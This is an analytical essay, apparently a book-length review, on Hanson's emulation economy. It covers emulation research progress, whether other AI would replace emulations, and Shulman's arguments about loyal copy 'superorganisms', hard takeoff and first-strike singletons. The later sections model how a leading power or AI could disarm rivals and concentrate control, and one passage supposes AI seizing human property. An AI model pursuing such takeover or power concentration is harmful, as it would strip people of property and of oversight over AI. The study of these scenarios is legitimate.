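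Alexander's more radical proposal combines two edits. One imitates a stimulant, but only in the parts of the brain where it improves concentration. The other gives the employer control of the worker's reward centre, the circuits that produce pleasure and motivation. Such a worker might never think, or want to think, about anything except the task. Its work might still sell for the cost of its hardware. But its consent would mean little if the employer could make any terms feel wonderful, and the employer would not need to offer pay, leisure or the promise of retirement to keep it working. Hanson's account of why order holds among emulations would then lose its basis.

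Hanson replies that human traits mostly exist because they are useful, so designers would do better to repair and reuse them than remove them. Even motivated workers produce more when they take breaks. People whose minds wander notice hidden problems, and those who attend only to the immediate task often lose out to colleagues who build relationships. He doubts that thoughtless workers would be the most productive early in the era of emulations.

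This is a good argument about managers, whose work is largely noticing problems and dealing with people, but it is weaker for a copy that lasts an hour. The book estimates that fatigue reduces performance by 0.1 per cent a minute, so such a copy would end 6 per cent below its best and never need a break. It would also have no career to protect and few colleagues to win over. An employer could apply the radical edit when the copy split off, leaving the original to go on living a recognisably human life with no memory of what its copies had been like.

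## Whether other forms of AI would replace emulations

Employers who want cheaper workers than emulations might use software that isn't derived from a human mind, instead of editing emulations. If such AI becomes capable and cheap before anyone emulates a human brain, Hanson's emulation economy never begins. If emulations come first and then build such AI, their economy may end early.

If other AI could do the same work on less hardware, emulations could not keep their jobs by accepting lower pay. Suppose an AI program does an hour's work on a tenth of the hardware that an emulation needs. Competition pushes the price of that work down to the rent on the AI's hardware, so an emulation earns a tenth of what it costs to run. Cheaper hardware would not help, because the price of the work would fall in the same proportion. Less productive human workers usually find some job because their time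 has no better use, but an emulation's hardware could be used more profitably to run the AI.

### How fast emulated researchers could build AI

Salamon and Shulman argue that emulated researchers would build general AI sooner than human researchers would, since emulations have the same abilities, run faster and can copy themselves. This argument is hard to fault, but it doesn't establish how much sooner.

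Take a problem that would occupy human researchers for 30 years. Emulations at a thousand times human speed would live through 30 years in 11 days, and they would finish in that time if the work were all thinking. But some research time goes on waiting for things that run at their own pace, such as a chip factory or a long computation. If that share is f, the calendar time in years is

30 × f + 30 × (1 − f) / 1,000

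The table also shows a problem that would take humans 200 years, the lower end of the range that Hanson's survey of AI researchers implied for human-level AI.

| Share of time spent waiting | 30-year problem | 200-year problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11 days | 73 days |
| 1% | 4 months | 2.2 years |
| 3% | 11 months | 6.2 years |
| 10% | 3 years | 20 years |

More machines would shorten some of the waiting. In the bottom row, the 30-year problem includes three years of waiting. If all of that is computing that researchers can split across machines, and their stock of machines doubles every month along with the economy, they finish it in less than five months. Extra machines would save much less time on calculations in which each step depends on the result of the previous one, or on experiments that require growing cells or building factories.

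Salamon points out that computers would seem slower to fast emulations. A program that runs for an hour would take six subjective weeks for a typical emulation. She mentions a joke by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months as computers improve. For emulations the drop would stop, since they speed up along with the computers. Salamon counts this as a safety advantage. Emulated researchers would also have less computing power per subjective year than human researchers have per year, which matters if progress in AI depends mainly on computing power.

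The emulations might also be slow. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the first emulations could run at most about five times human speed. The hardware has to update every neuron once per 0.1 milliseconds of the brain's own time, which at five times human speed leaves 20 microseconds for each update. The calculation takes about 11 microseconds, and the chips need the rest to exchange signals. At ten times human speed, each update would have only 10 microseconds, which is too short for the calculation alone. At five times, the 30-year problem would take at least six years.

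This limit applies to a group of about 20,000 general-purpose AI chips. Hardware designed for brains, with a small processor for each cluster of neurons, might run emulations much faster. But at Hanson's typical thousandfold speed, each update would have to finish in a tenth of a microsecond, and light travels only 30 metres in that time. Reaching that speed therefore requires hardware very different from today's.

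### Hanson's reply

Hanson thinks that progress in AI is slow and spread over many fields. Each researcher in his survey described progress in one speciality, but a machine that could replace human workers would need advances in nearly all specialities, so a single breakthrough would not be enough. A review on the blog Bayesian Investor says Hanson assumes "many subjective centuries" of emulated life before anyone builds AI from scratch, and ranks this among the book's most uncertain assumptions.

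Slow progress alone would not make the era last a year or two, since emulations could do two centuries of pure thought in only 73 days. But the research would take one to two calendar years if between 0.4 and 0.9 per cent of it were unavoidable waiting, which is a modest requirement. Given Hanson's estimate of how much research remains, his era could easily last as long as he says, and bottlenecks could make it last much longer.

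Having more researchers would shorten the time needed. If the rate of progress rises with the square root of their number, a hundred times as many researchers would do two centuries' work in 20 years at human speed, or in about a week at a thousand times human speed. Bottlenecks would then account for nearly all the remaining time.

The weaker part of Hanson's reply is the estimate of two centuries or more. He was still describing much the same economy in 2023, but he collected the survey answers before the current generation of language models. These models use one general method to write, program and answer questions in many subjects, which is evidence against the view that AI must advance separately in each field. If the remaining progress takes a few decades, Salamon's argument becomes much stronger.

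Competition could push emulations to build their own replacements even though they might not want to. A clan that replaced its workers with AI that ran on a tenth of the hardware would cut its running costs by 90 percent, which would give it an advantage until its rivals did the same. Holding the research back would require every clan capable of it to refrain, or an authority that could stop those that did not.

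### What neuroscientists have mapped and simulated

All of this assumes that emulations arrive first. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) surveys progress since Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap. The table combines that survey with two later results, a map of a male fruit fly's central nervous system (Live Science, *New map of a male fly central nervous system*, 2026) and a simulation of a mouse brain (SciTechDaily, *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic*, 2025).

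| Animal | Neurons in the brain | Wiring mapped | Largest or best simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 in the whole body | about ten whole nervous systems | simple movements in a virtual body |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | female brain; male brain and nerve cord | whole brain, with simplified neurons |
| Larval zebrafish | under a million | whole brain scanned, tracing unfinished in 2025 | mostly single circuits |
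| Mouse | 70 million | one cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | nearly 10 million neurons of the cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | one cubic millimetre, about a millionth of the brain | 86 billion simplified neurons, wiring mostly guessed |

The male fly map, published in *Cell* on 3 September 2026, covers more than 166,000 neurons. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. A mouse brain has over 400 times as many neurons, and a human brain about half a million times as many.

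The human simulation showed that a computer can handle a very large number of simple neurons, but it did not model anyone's mind. As Max Schons explains in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), researchers at Fudan University in China extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan, at a resolution a million times coarser than the width of a cell. They gave each neuron an average of 600 connections, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The model ran on 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs, which are also used for AI) at 1/120th of natural speed.

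A wiring map also leaves out how strongly and when each neuron responds. Researchers have to record living brains to learn this. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about 80 per cent of the larval zebrafish brain and half of the worm's neurons. They last minutes to hours and are usually too slow to catch individual signals. In mice, the limit is about a million neurons, roughly 1 per cent of the brain.

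### How researchers checked the fly

In 2024, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, built a model from the complete wiring of a female fly's brain. They fed simulated sugar signals into its taste neurons, let the activity spread, and compared the result with recordings from real flies. The firing rates matched reasonably well, and the model reproduced the brain activity behind feeding and grooming. But most of the model's neurons were inactive during the test, and it could not fly, court or learn.

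In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself and looked for food, and its chief executive announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026) explains that Eon connected the Berkeley brain model to an existing virtual body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program read the activity of a few hand-picked neurons and converted it into commands such as "turn left" or "groom". Controllers already built into the body then produced the movements. A real fly uses about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord to do this, and Eon simulated none of them. A short script telling the body to groom when dusty and eat when it touched sugar would have produced much the same video.

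*'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* (The Transmitter, 2026) describes an experiment by Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington. The team connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained an artificial neural network to translate between them. The fly walked, which suggests that realistic movement is weak evidence that a brain model is accurate. A better test compares the model's internal activity with a real animal's, including after researchers switch particular neurons on or off, and checks that a randomly wired network does worse. Philip Shiu, who led the Berkeley model and is now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

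Most of these models would not make useful workers even at human scale, because they cannot learn. The LessWrong memo points out that they keep the strengths of their connections fixed. A human emulation of this kind might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form lasting memories. That would rule out even Hanson's short-lived copies, which have to remember at the end of an hour what they were doing at the start.

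Learning may be the hardest part to model. Researchers can examine connections at full resolution only in dead tissue, so they cannot watch a connection change over several days. Small errors could also matter a lot, since common drugs and sleep loss alter memory and personality. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning might resemble the original person after years on a drug.

### What a mouse or human brain would need

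Schons thinks researchers could accurately emulate a fly or a young fish in three to eight years, for about $100 million. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and the first human emulation in the late 2040s for tens of billions. He adds that the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer, possibly until nearly 2100.

His optimism comes from recent progress in mapping. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that a complete map of a mouse brain could take 17 years, with $7 billion to $21 billion for people to correct the tracing of neurons. Schons now thinks five years and $100 million would be enough, for three reasons:

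- Researchers can swell brain tissue to 20 times its normal size and photograph it with ordinary light microscopes.
- Protein "barcodes" can give each neuron its own colour.
- An AI program from Google reduces the human correction work by a factor of about 80.

Mapping a human brain remains much further off. Correcting the tracing of a single rodent neuron has cost about $1,000, but a billion-dollar map of a human brain would have to cost only about one cent per neuron in total.

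Other published forecasts vary widely. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human emulation as "likely a few decades away". The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* (2026) reports that Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years, but this plan deserves little weight given what Eon's fly could do. Sandberg's 2014 forecast used a Monte Carlo model, which draws random values for the uncertain quantities, calculates an arrival date, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of dates.

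Even Schons's date is for a generic human brain, built from the data of many individuals, but Hanson's economy needs copies of particular people who are already skilled. A generic emulation would first have to grow up. Twenty years of education would take a week at a thousand times human speed, or four years at five times. The result would be a new person whose talents nobody knew in advance.

### Which is likely to come first

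Brain emulation receives far fewer resources than AI. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. The LessWrong memo puts the field's funding in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, compared with hundreds of billions for AI.

The memo also estimates what each would cost to run. One emulation at human speed would need about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mainly to hold the state of its connections in memory. At $2 per chip-hour, that is $40,000 an hour, or 200 times the hourly cost of a senior professional. An AI model in 2026 can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, while an emulation would take several hours and cost more than $100,000.

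The memo uses a forecast that the world will have the equivalent of 40 million H100 chips for AI by the end of 2026. These could run about 2,000 emulations or, at 8 to 16 chips per copy, 2.5 to 5 million copies of a leading AI model. One copy of a model is not equivalent to one person, and the memo acknowledges that some of these comparisons are not like for like. The estimates are rough, and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the appendices behind them. But even a tenfold error would not close the gap.

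Better chips will not necessarily close the price gap between emulations and other AI, because they make both cheaper. If computing prices halve every two years, as in Hanson's growth model, the cost of running an emulation would take 15 years to fall to $200 an hour and 31 years to fall to the $1 an hour assumed in earlier examples. Other AI would benefit from the same fall in prices, and its designers could also improve its software without having to preserve a particular person.

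The memo predicts AI that matches human abilities within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10. If that is right, such AI would arrive before Schons's date for the first human emulation and might then help to build emulations quickly. The memo estimates that this would take at least six months and more likely over a year, because neurons in a dish need one to three months to mature, researchers would want to test the method on mice, and chemically preparing a human brain takes weeks. These emulations would enter an economy that already had cheaper workers. People who wanted a particular person back might still value them, but they would not dominate the labour market.

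For emulations to arrive before AI that could replace them, as Hanson assumes, AI progress would therefore have to stall for decades, or governments would have to stop it. A stall is possible, since forecasts of AI have failed before. A worldwide ban is hard to reconcile with Hanson's scenario, which assumes strong competition and no authority that can limit copying. Governments that could stop everyone from developing AI for 20 years could probably also control who ran emulations, and they would have a similar reason to do so.

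### AI that borrows from the brain

Neuroscience might also produce brain-like AI before it produces an emulation. Salamon says that emulation needs computer hardware, brain imaging, and computational neuroscience to interpret the images. All three would also help people build brain-like AI. Someone who discovers how the cortex learns could use the principle in a new program without knowing how any one person's neurons connect, whereas an emulation needs both. A project to develop emulation before other AI, for safety reasons, might therefore help people build brain-like AI first.

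Some neuroscientists hope for such discoveries. In a statement quoted by Live Science, Carlos Ribeiro, whose team contributed to the male fly map, said the fly's nervous system could suggest principles for more efficient artificial systems. So far the effect appears small. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* describes current AI as fundamentally different from brains, and the LessWrong memo calculates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. Salamon's concern would be more serious if current methods stopped improving and researchers turned to the brain for new ones. Emulation would also have its best chance of arriving first in that case.

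Engineers could also use a completed emulation to build its replacement. They could record its activity and train an ordinary neural network to reproduce it, a technique called distillation. The memo cites an estimate that the brain's useful work needs about 10^15 operations a second, hundreds of times fewer than a detailed emulation needs. If distillation captured all of that saving, work that cost $1 on an emulation would cost less than half a cent on the new network.

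Such a network might copy a person's behavior without copying what causes it. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would either remember or know that it did not. A network trained on brain activity would have far more to learn from. According to the memo, it could probably imitate a person over a few seconds, but probably could not follow how someone's beliefs and memories develop over years. Many jobs do not require that, so distilled workers could start by taking over the short tasks that Hanson gives to short-lived copies.

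### What carries over to other copyable workers

Much of Hanson's economic analysis requires only workers that are cheap to copy. His growth model shows that rapid growth, falling pay for human labour and competition down to the cost of hardware could occur without emulations. So could the spreading of training costs over millions of copies, and the theft of trained workers. Objections to these conclusions also apply to other forms of AI. Caplan says that political, social and technological bottlenecks will prevent the world economy from ever doubling in a year, let alone a month, and he applies this to AI of every kind.

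Some of Hanson's results would not hold for AI programs, because they do not have to be whole human minds. In his emulation economy, lawyers and janitors earn nearly equal pay. That would change with AI, because developers can use a small model for an easy job and a large one for a hard job. Hanson's employers also save by using short-lived copies, but they would not get that saving from software that never rests. An economy of emulations would end if better AI replaced its workers, whereas an economy of AI workers could go through many such replacements, because each would be an ordinary product upgrade.

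Hanson's account of emulations' daily life depends heavily on human psychology. Workers that do not want friendship, romance, religion, leisure or retirement would have no obvious reason to pursue them. Caplan thinks even emulations would differ only modestly from such workers, since employers would choose robot-like people to copy. He dismisses talk of emulations' love lives and religiosity as silly. But even a very obedient person needs sleep and grows old, and Hanson's forecasts about working hours and retirement rely on those facts.

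Biological humans would also be less secure if other forms of AI replaced emulations. Unlike Hanson's emulated workers, an AI program that never retires has no stake in keeping retirees' savings safe. Firms that own AI would still need courts and contracts to deal with one another, and these might also protect human investors, provided the firms keep control of their AI. Caplan expects humans to stay in charge of robot-like AI, but he is thinking of docile emulated people, whose wants are still human. Salamon argues that AIs could have a much wider range of goals than humans or even animals do, and that most large-scale changes to the world would kill us. An AI without resentment, pride or any other human motive for revolt could still take people's property because it had a use for the land and energy.

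## Whether clans would become superorganisms and concentrate power

Hanson's economy depends on competition among many clans, firms and governments. It would end if one of them gained control of the rest. Nick Bostrom calls that outcome a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency might be a government, a treaty system or one mind.

Shulman argues that copying makes a singleton easier to form because it favours superorganisms, which he defines as groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Members of a clan share an origin and a reputation, but each can still put its own future first, so a clan need not be a superorganism.

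### Shulman's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. Copies that accept deletion can do every short task from a saved state of peak performance.
2. Such copies also allow the mass testing of training methods described earlier.
3. Copies that return to a saved state before their values change keep the same loyalties, so they can trust one another without a court.
4. When wages only just cover the cost of hardware, even a modest productivity advantage lets a group outbid emulations that refuse deletion.
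5. Superorganisms therefore come to make up most of the population, unless a worldwide authority prevents it.

To work from a peak state, an emulation saves its state regularly and finds out when it performs best. For each short task, the group starts a copy from that saved state, deletes it when the task is done, and gives the hardware to another copy. If a job requires preparation, the emulation studies the material first, saves a new state and splits into copies that each do part of the job. Shulman thinks this could raise productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour.

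If an ordinary emulation works 12 hours of each 24-hour subjective day and averages 70 per cent of its best performance, it does the equivalent of 8.4 hours of its best work a day. Fresh copies of its best state would do 24 hours of such work on the same hardware in the same time, nearly three times as much.

Some training methods will work only on the person they were developed for, so rivals who learned about them could not use them. Shulman thinks that the more common such methods are, the further ahead a superorganism can get.

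The third step concerns trust. Trainers can question copies of a saved state, put them in staged situations and observe their software to learn whom they are loyal to. Every later copy starts with the same loyalties and stops running before experience can change them. Such copies could also maintain a cartel. Separate clans that agree to limit copying are each tempted to cheat, as the earlier wage example showed, but a member of a superorganism gains nothing it wants by making extra copies. The group could therefore recover the cost of improving its workers without relying on patents or courts.

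The fourth step requires only a small productivity advantage. If members of a superorganism produce 5 per cent more per hour of hardware, competition lowers the price of an hour's ordinary work from $1 to about 95 cents. An emulation that refuses deletion then loses almost 5 cents an hour. Savings of $1,000 would cover that loss for 21,000 subjective hours, or 21 hours of clock time at a thousand times human speed.

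### Who would agree to be deleted

Shulman thinks that some people already hold suitable views. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness and continuity, rather than identity. These consist of links, such as memory and intention, between a person at one time and a person at another. On this view, a copy that ends after an hour loses little, because a fresh copy of the saved state has all its memories except those of that hour.

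In a 2009 survey, philosophers considered Parfit's teletransporter, which destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Shulman acknowledges that the survey covered only a person's successors. A deleted copy has no successor, and a copy that lives on is more like its sibling, since both come from the same saved state.

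Other motives could also lead a clan's copies to act as a superorganism. A soldier who would die for her country once might do so a hundred million times, if other copies could take up her projects. Someone who judges actions only by their results might accept being replaced by a copy that will do more good. Even a person who cared only about her own successors would want them to care about one another. For example, if Alice cares equally about the two copies she will split into, her wishes are best served when each copy values the other as much as itself.

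If one person in a million is suitable, a world of eight billion has about 8,000 candidates. That is enough for Hanson's economy, which needs only about a thousand originals, but the best of 8,000 people will usually be less able than the best of eight billion. The peak-state gain would have to make up for that difference. If one person in ten is suitable, hardly any talent is lost.

### A war that costs 90 per cent of the population

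Shulman illustrates the political danger with two powers, one of superorganisms and the other of self-concerned individuals. Each could completely destroy the other in a first strike, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. A self-concerned individual who supports an attack therefore faces a 90 per cent chance of death. A superorganism would lose 90 per cent of its copies, but it already deletes and replaces copies every day, so the threat of retaliation would deter it less.

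A superorganism that loses 90% of its population in attacking a rival must grow tenfold to recover, which is about 3.3 doublings. If its hardware doubles every month, this takes a little over three months, or less if it captures the rival's resources. Suppose each side would eventually hold half of the world's resources in peace. A successful attack then doubles the superorganism's eventual share but delays its growth by about three months. For a self-concerned individual with a one-in-ten chance of surviving, the attack is worthwhile only if life after victory is more than ten times as good as life in peace.

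The example shows that a threat to kill people may not deter an attacker that doesn't mind losing them. Superorganisms wouldn't necessarily be aggressive, though, since one that valued peace would have no reason to attack. A defender could also threaten what a superorganism does value, for instance by targeting its saved states and chip factories instead of its population.

Recovery in three months assumes that enough factories survive to rebuild the hardware and that no other power takes advantage of the attacker's losses in the meantime. A third power that had been the attacker's equal would be ten times its size after the war, and would stay ten times larger for as long as both grew at the same rate.

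Self-concerned emulations might also fear the attack less than Shulman supposes. If they regard being restarted from an archive copy as survival, and copies are made as often as Hanson describes, they would lose only a few minutes of memory and then wait for new hardware. The contrast in Shulman's example therefore depends partly on the self-concerned power not regarding a restart as survival, or on the retaliation destroying its archives.

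### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied in 2011 that ordinary contracts, property and trade would deliver most of the gains that Shulman describes. Farmers who could not grow enough food on their land faced starvation, and those who used resources better often displaced them, even though farmers were not devoted to one another. Similarly, the terms that emulations accept before copying would free hardware for better workers. Hanson expects some selection for people who accept such deals peacefully, but much less than devotion to a superorganism would require.

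His second objection is that resetting copies sacrifices innovation. Workers in different jobs learn different things, which may be hard to merge into one mind. A group that makes only brief copies of one central emulation must therefore choose the version that does best on average, which may be much worse at each task than a specialist. Learning a thousand trades at five subjective years each would take the central emulation 5,000 subjective years, far longer than Hanson expects a mind to stay flexible.

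Shulman's method of saving a new state after training can produce specialists, but the group then has a thousand different saved states. Each specialist has had five years of different experience, so the trainers must check a thousand sets of loyalties instead of one. If the specialists need further training whenever their trades change, the trainers must repeat the checks each time.

Hanson suspects that Shulman pictures a mind's values as a small file that any part of a large system could easily store. He thinks values may be hard to separate from the rest of a mind. As parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change too, and finding and correcting those changes could take a lot of resources. He adds that even minds with identical values can coordinate poorly.

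Hanson thinks that making minds much more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility. Genetic and cultural evolution have been fitting people into loyal teams for a very long time, so if much greater loyalty had no drawbacks, we should already have it.

Hanson also observes that the systems that win in biology and in human organisations tend to share values closely on small scales and much less on large ones. The parts of one brain are better aligned than the members of a species, and a firm is better aligned than a nation. He accepts that all the workers in one trade may be copies of a single highly trained emulation, and that this would help them coordinate. But he concludes that the advantage would at most make organisations somewhat larger, and sees no reason to expect one that covers the world.

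LessWrong readers discussed the exchange in *Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman's recent paper* (2011). One objected that the parts of a future system would not develop separately, because information is easy to share and light travels fast. Hanson answered that he meant only that the parts would not be completely interdependent. Shulman replied that he did not presume emulations would come first, and thought they probably would not. He had asked what would follow if they did, and believed that some of the conclusions also applied to other kinds of AI.

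### What is left of the argument

If emulation works at all, superorganisms would gain from using copies in their peak state, but so would other clans. In Hanson's economy, self-interested clans use short-lived copies that don't regard their own end as death. Competition would favour these clans over emulations that refuse to make such copies, but it wouldn't favour devotion to a group.

Mass testing doesn't require devotion either. Shulman calls deletion essential because it frees hardware, but pausing or slow retirement frees nearly as much.

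The premise about loyalty partly holds. Resetting a copy to a saved state restores the whole mind, so nobody has to locate its values, and Hanson's objection that values are hard to separate matters little. The objection matters much more for copies that must keep learning for years. Resetting should therefore work well for short, standard tasks and poorly for research or management.

Shared values alone are also not enough to make a clan a superorganism. A reader commenting on Hanson's post points out that copies who all put the individual first would gain little as a group. If hardware runs short, two copies that each want to survive are rivals. The original must already care more about the group than about itself, or training must produce that preference.

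Resetting copies to a saved state also creates a weakness. A rival who steals one copy can try arguments, bribes and tricks on it until something works. A million attempts of one subjective hour each would cost about $1 million at $1 per subjective hour, and a thousand computers running at a thousand times human speed would finish them in an hour. Whatever worked would probably work on every copy of that saved state, and none of them would remember the attack. The group could protect itself by changing states often or using several originals, but it would have to check the loyalty of each new state or original.

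Still, a government could use superorganisms even if they were rare in the rest of the economy. Shulman imagines billions of copies of a few saved states staffing the army, the police and the civil service, where loyalty often matters more than new ideas. Today's rulers depend on soldiers and officials who may refuse an order or change their minds. Resetting copies to their saved states could remove much of that dependence, so Hanson may be right about most firms and still underestimate how concentrated power could become.

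In *"Evicting" Brain Emulations* (2008), part of an earlier debate with Hanson, Shulman argues that the economy Hanson describes already requires this degree of obedience. He imagines millions of copies of Alice, a programmer, running on one of Google's server farms. A new programming language makes her skills obsolete, and copies of Bob, who knows the new language, can pay more for the hardware. If the Alices resist eviction, they have many potential allies, since most emulations expect to be evicted too, and together they could take investors' property. If they submit, emulations are obedient enough for someone to use them to build a singleton.

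Shulman's dilemma leaves out the possibility that people are obedient enough to accept eviction but not obedient enough to conquer the world. Most tenants leave when a court orders them to, because resisting would make things worse for them and they have somewhere else to go, but they would not fight a war for the landlord. Slow retirement could give the Alices somewhere to go at little cost. If the only alternative is deletion, the dilemma is much harder to avoid.

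### A developer's early lead

A singleton could also form before there are many clans, if the first group to build a working emulation uses its lead to stop everyone else. Hanson (2008), in *Emulations Go Foom*, thinks this is unlikely. Once an attempt with a 1 per cent chance of success costs less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups will try. News of a success would attract enormous investment, and he doubts that the leader could be much more than a year ahead. The leader would look for cheaper ways to run its emulation, and start selling once the emulation cost less than some profession's wages. Information would leak, and rivals would catch up. At most, Hanson expects a leading nation to dominate the world as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution.

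A one-year lead could make a country far larger than its rivals. In an economy that doubles every 15 years, a country needs a 45-year lead to be eight times the size of its rivals. In one that doubles every month, a three-month lead is enough, and a year's lead would make the country about 4,000 times larger. These figures overstate the leader's advantage at first, because growth speeds up only after emulations become cheap. If the leader sells emulations abroad, its customers will grow quickly too, so a year's lead would be safe mainly if the leader shared the technology.

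Emulations may also become useful suddenly, which would leave a rival whose technology is almost good enough with nothing to sell. In a conversation quoted in Issawiki's *Discontinuities in usefulness of whole brain emulation technology*, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests that the quality of an emulation's output rises sharply once the underlying technology crosses a threshold, which would centralise the economic shock, and Hanson agrees.

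The size of the jump depends on whether scanning, hardware or modelling is ready last. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, Bostrom notes that the order also affects how much warning people will have. If computing power comes last, the first emulations will be slow and expensive, and other groups will be waiting for the same chips. If a good model of brain cells comes last, cheap hardware may already be plentiful, and whoever develops the model could run many fast copies almost immediately.

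In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008), Shulman describes how a leader might extend its advantage. When its emulations cost less than human engineers, it can use them to improve emulation itself. Let s be the researcher-years of work done so far, h the amount of hardware, and e the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Then

ds/dt = h × e(s)

Knowledge grows at a rate equal to the number of researchers, and more knowledge allows the same hardware to run more of them. Whatever the exact relationship between knowledge and the number of researchers each unit of hardware can run, a project with ten times the hardware reaches a given level of knowledge in a tenth of the time.

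The outcome depends heavily on how much each new piece of knowledge helps. Suppose 5,000 people took ten years to build the first useful emulation, so s starts at 50,000 researcher-years. The table shows how long the project would then need to make its emulations ten times cheaper to run.

| Gain in efficiency when knowledge doubles | Starting with 10 million emulated researchers | Starting with 400,000 |
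|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 days | 3.5 months |
| 41% | 33 days | 2.3 years |
| 19% | 6.7 years | 170 years |

Knowledge keeps doubling at a steady rate in the top row, while in the other two each doubling takes longer than the last. An explosion in capability therefore requires high returns to research as well as a lot of hardware. The formula also treats ten million researchers as ten million times as productive as one, and it leaves out time spent waiting for experiments.

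Shulman expects a government to have enough hardware for "many millions" of copies. The figures in the 2026 LessWrong memo suggest fewer. To cost no more than a $200-an-hour professional, an emulation could use only about 100 Nvidia H100 chips. At that rate, all the AI chips forecast for the end of 2026 could run about 400,000 emulations, the number used in the table. There will be more chips by the time anyone can emulate a human brain, but a single project may control only a fraction of them.

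Hanson's main economic objection is the opportunity cost of using emulations for in-house research. Suppose an emulated engineer costs $20 an hour to run and could earn $200 working for someone else. Keeping that engineer in-house costs the leader $200 an hour in lost income, as much as a rival pays a human engineer. Hanson thinks the leader has no special advantage in research because anyone with money can invest. The economist James Miller adds that a rival with a promising design could borrow whatever it needed.

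This reasoning works for a few engineers. But if the leader offered a million for hire, their wage would fall far below $200, and the leader would reveal what it had. Using them in-house therefore costs the leader much less than the $200 wage suggests, while rivals can't buy a million trained engineers at any price until somebody sells emulations. Much then depends on whether the leader sells early. Hanson thinks the revenue would be irresistible. Shulman thinks a monopoly would become more valuable if its owner first improved the product in secret, and that any president who understood the stakes would nationalise the firm.

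Shulman and Hanson also disagree about secrecy and loyalty. Shulman points out that companies and armies often keep technical secrets for months. He imagines a government that scans only loyal experts, tests their copies exhaustively and resets them regularly. Hanson asks, "Ever watch twins fight, or ideologues fragment into factions?" He expects firms to choose people for their sanity and earning power rather than their loyalty. Hanson's description fits a commercial project better than a military one, so the danger depends partly on which kind of project develops emulations first.

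Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer a simple test of when a leader can shut out its rivals, developed for superintelligent AI. The leader succeeds if

attack time < lag + defence time

Lag is how far behind the rival is, and attack time and defence time are how long each takes to prepare and carry out. In one example, the average lag is 60 units of time, an attack takes 6 and a defence 3, and a single power almost certainly wins. With a lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and a defence time of 3, the chance of a single power winning falls to 0.3 per cent.

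If the leader in emulation is a year ahead and its rival needs another month to defend itself, any attack that takes less than 13 months succeeds. Emulations running at a thousand times human speed would have over a thousand subjective years to plan the attack, while their rivals still worked at human speed. An attack might take too long mainly because building weapons and moving them into place would not speed up nearly as much.

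The test assumes that the leader wants to attack. Hanson says war is increasingly rare, and he thinks talk of a race that somebody must win could itself lead to war. The United States had nuclear weapons for four years before the Soviet Union did and never used them to disarm it. But Miller recalls that the mathematician John von Neumann advocated a first strike, and a bloodless way to disarm rivals would tempt more people than nuclear war would. Shulman expects most leaders to begin by disarming others, and to kill only if necessary to stop rivals from catching up.

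### A second technological leap

Even if power is still divided among many groups after emulations arrive, it may not stay that way. In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers a second transition, in which one power gains control when a more capable kind of AI replaces emulations.

If the growth rate jumped again by as much as in past changes of era, 64- to 256-fold, an emulation economy that had doubled every month would double every 3 to 11 hours. A one-day lead over a rival, which would have made the leader only about 2 per cent larger before the jump, would then make it 4 to 340 times larger.

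Rivals could also respond faster the second time. During the first transition, human governments would have to react to emulated researchers, but by the second, every major power would have emulated officials and engineers working at similar speeds. If the usual lag between rivals shrank in proportion to the doubling time, the second transition would be no more dangerous than the first.

Secrets might last longer among emulations than among humans, because a short-lived copy ends before it can gossip or join a competitor. Hanson's argument that leaks limit every lead is based on human engineers, who change jobs and talk to friends. If ending copies early stopped most leaks, rivals would have to rediscover each advance or steal it by breaking into computers.

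Some powers might try to prevent dominance by blocking mergers and breaking up any group that grew too large. A reader in *Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman's recent paper* suggested a worldwide monopolies commission. Shulman answered that a commission able to overcome any local challenge would itself be a singleton. A looser alliance that united against whoever was strongest would not be a singleton, but it would have to notice a new lead and act before it became decisive.

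### Unification by treaty

In the same chapter, Bostrom discusses how competing powers might also form a singleton by agreement. A treaty could benefit all the parties by sparing them wars and arms races. But an ordinary treaty is hard to enforce, because each side fears that the other will cheat in secret, and inspectors who look closely enough to catch cheating will also learn military secrets.

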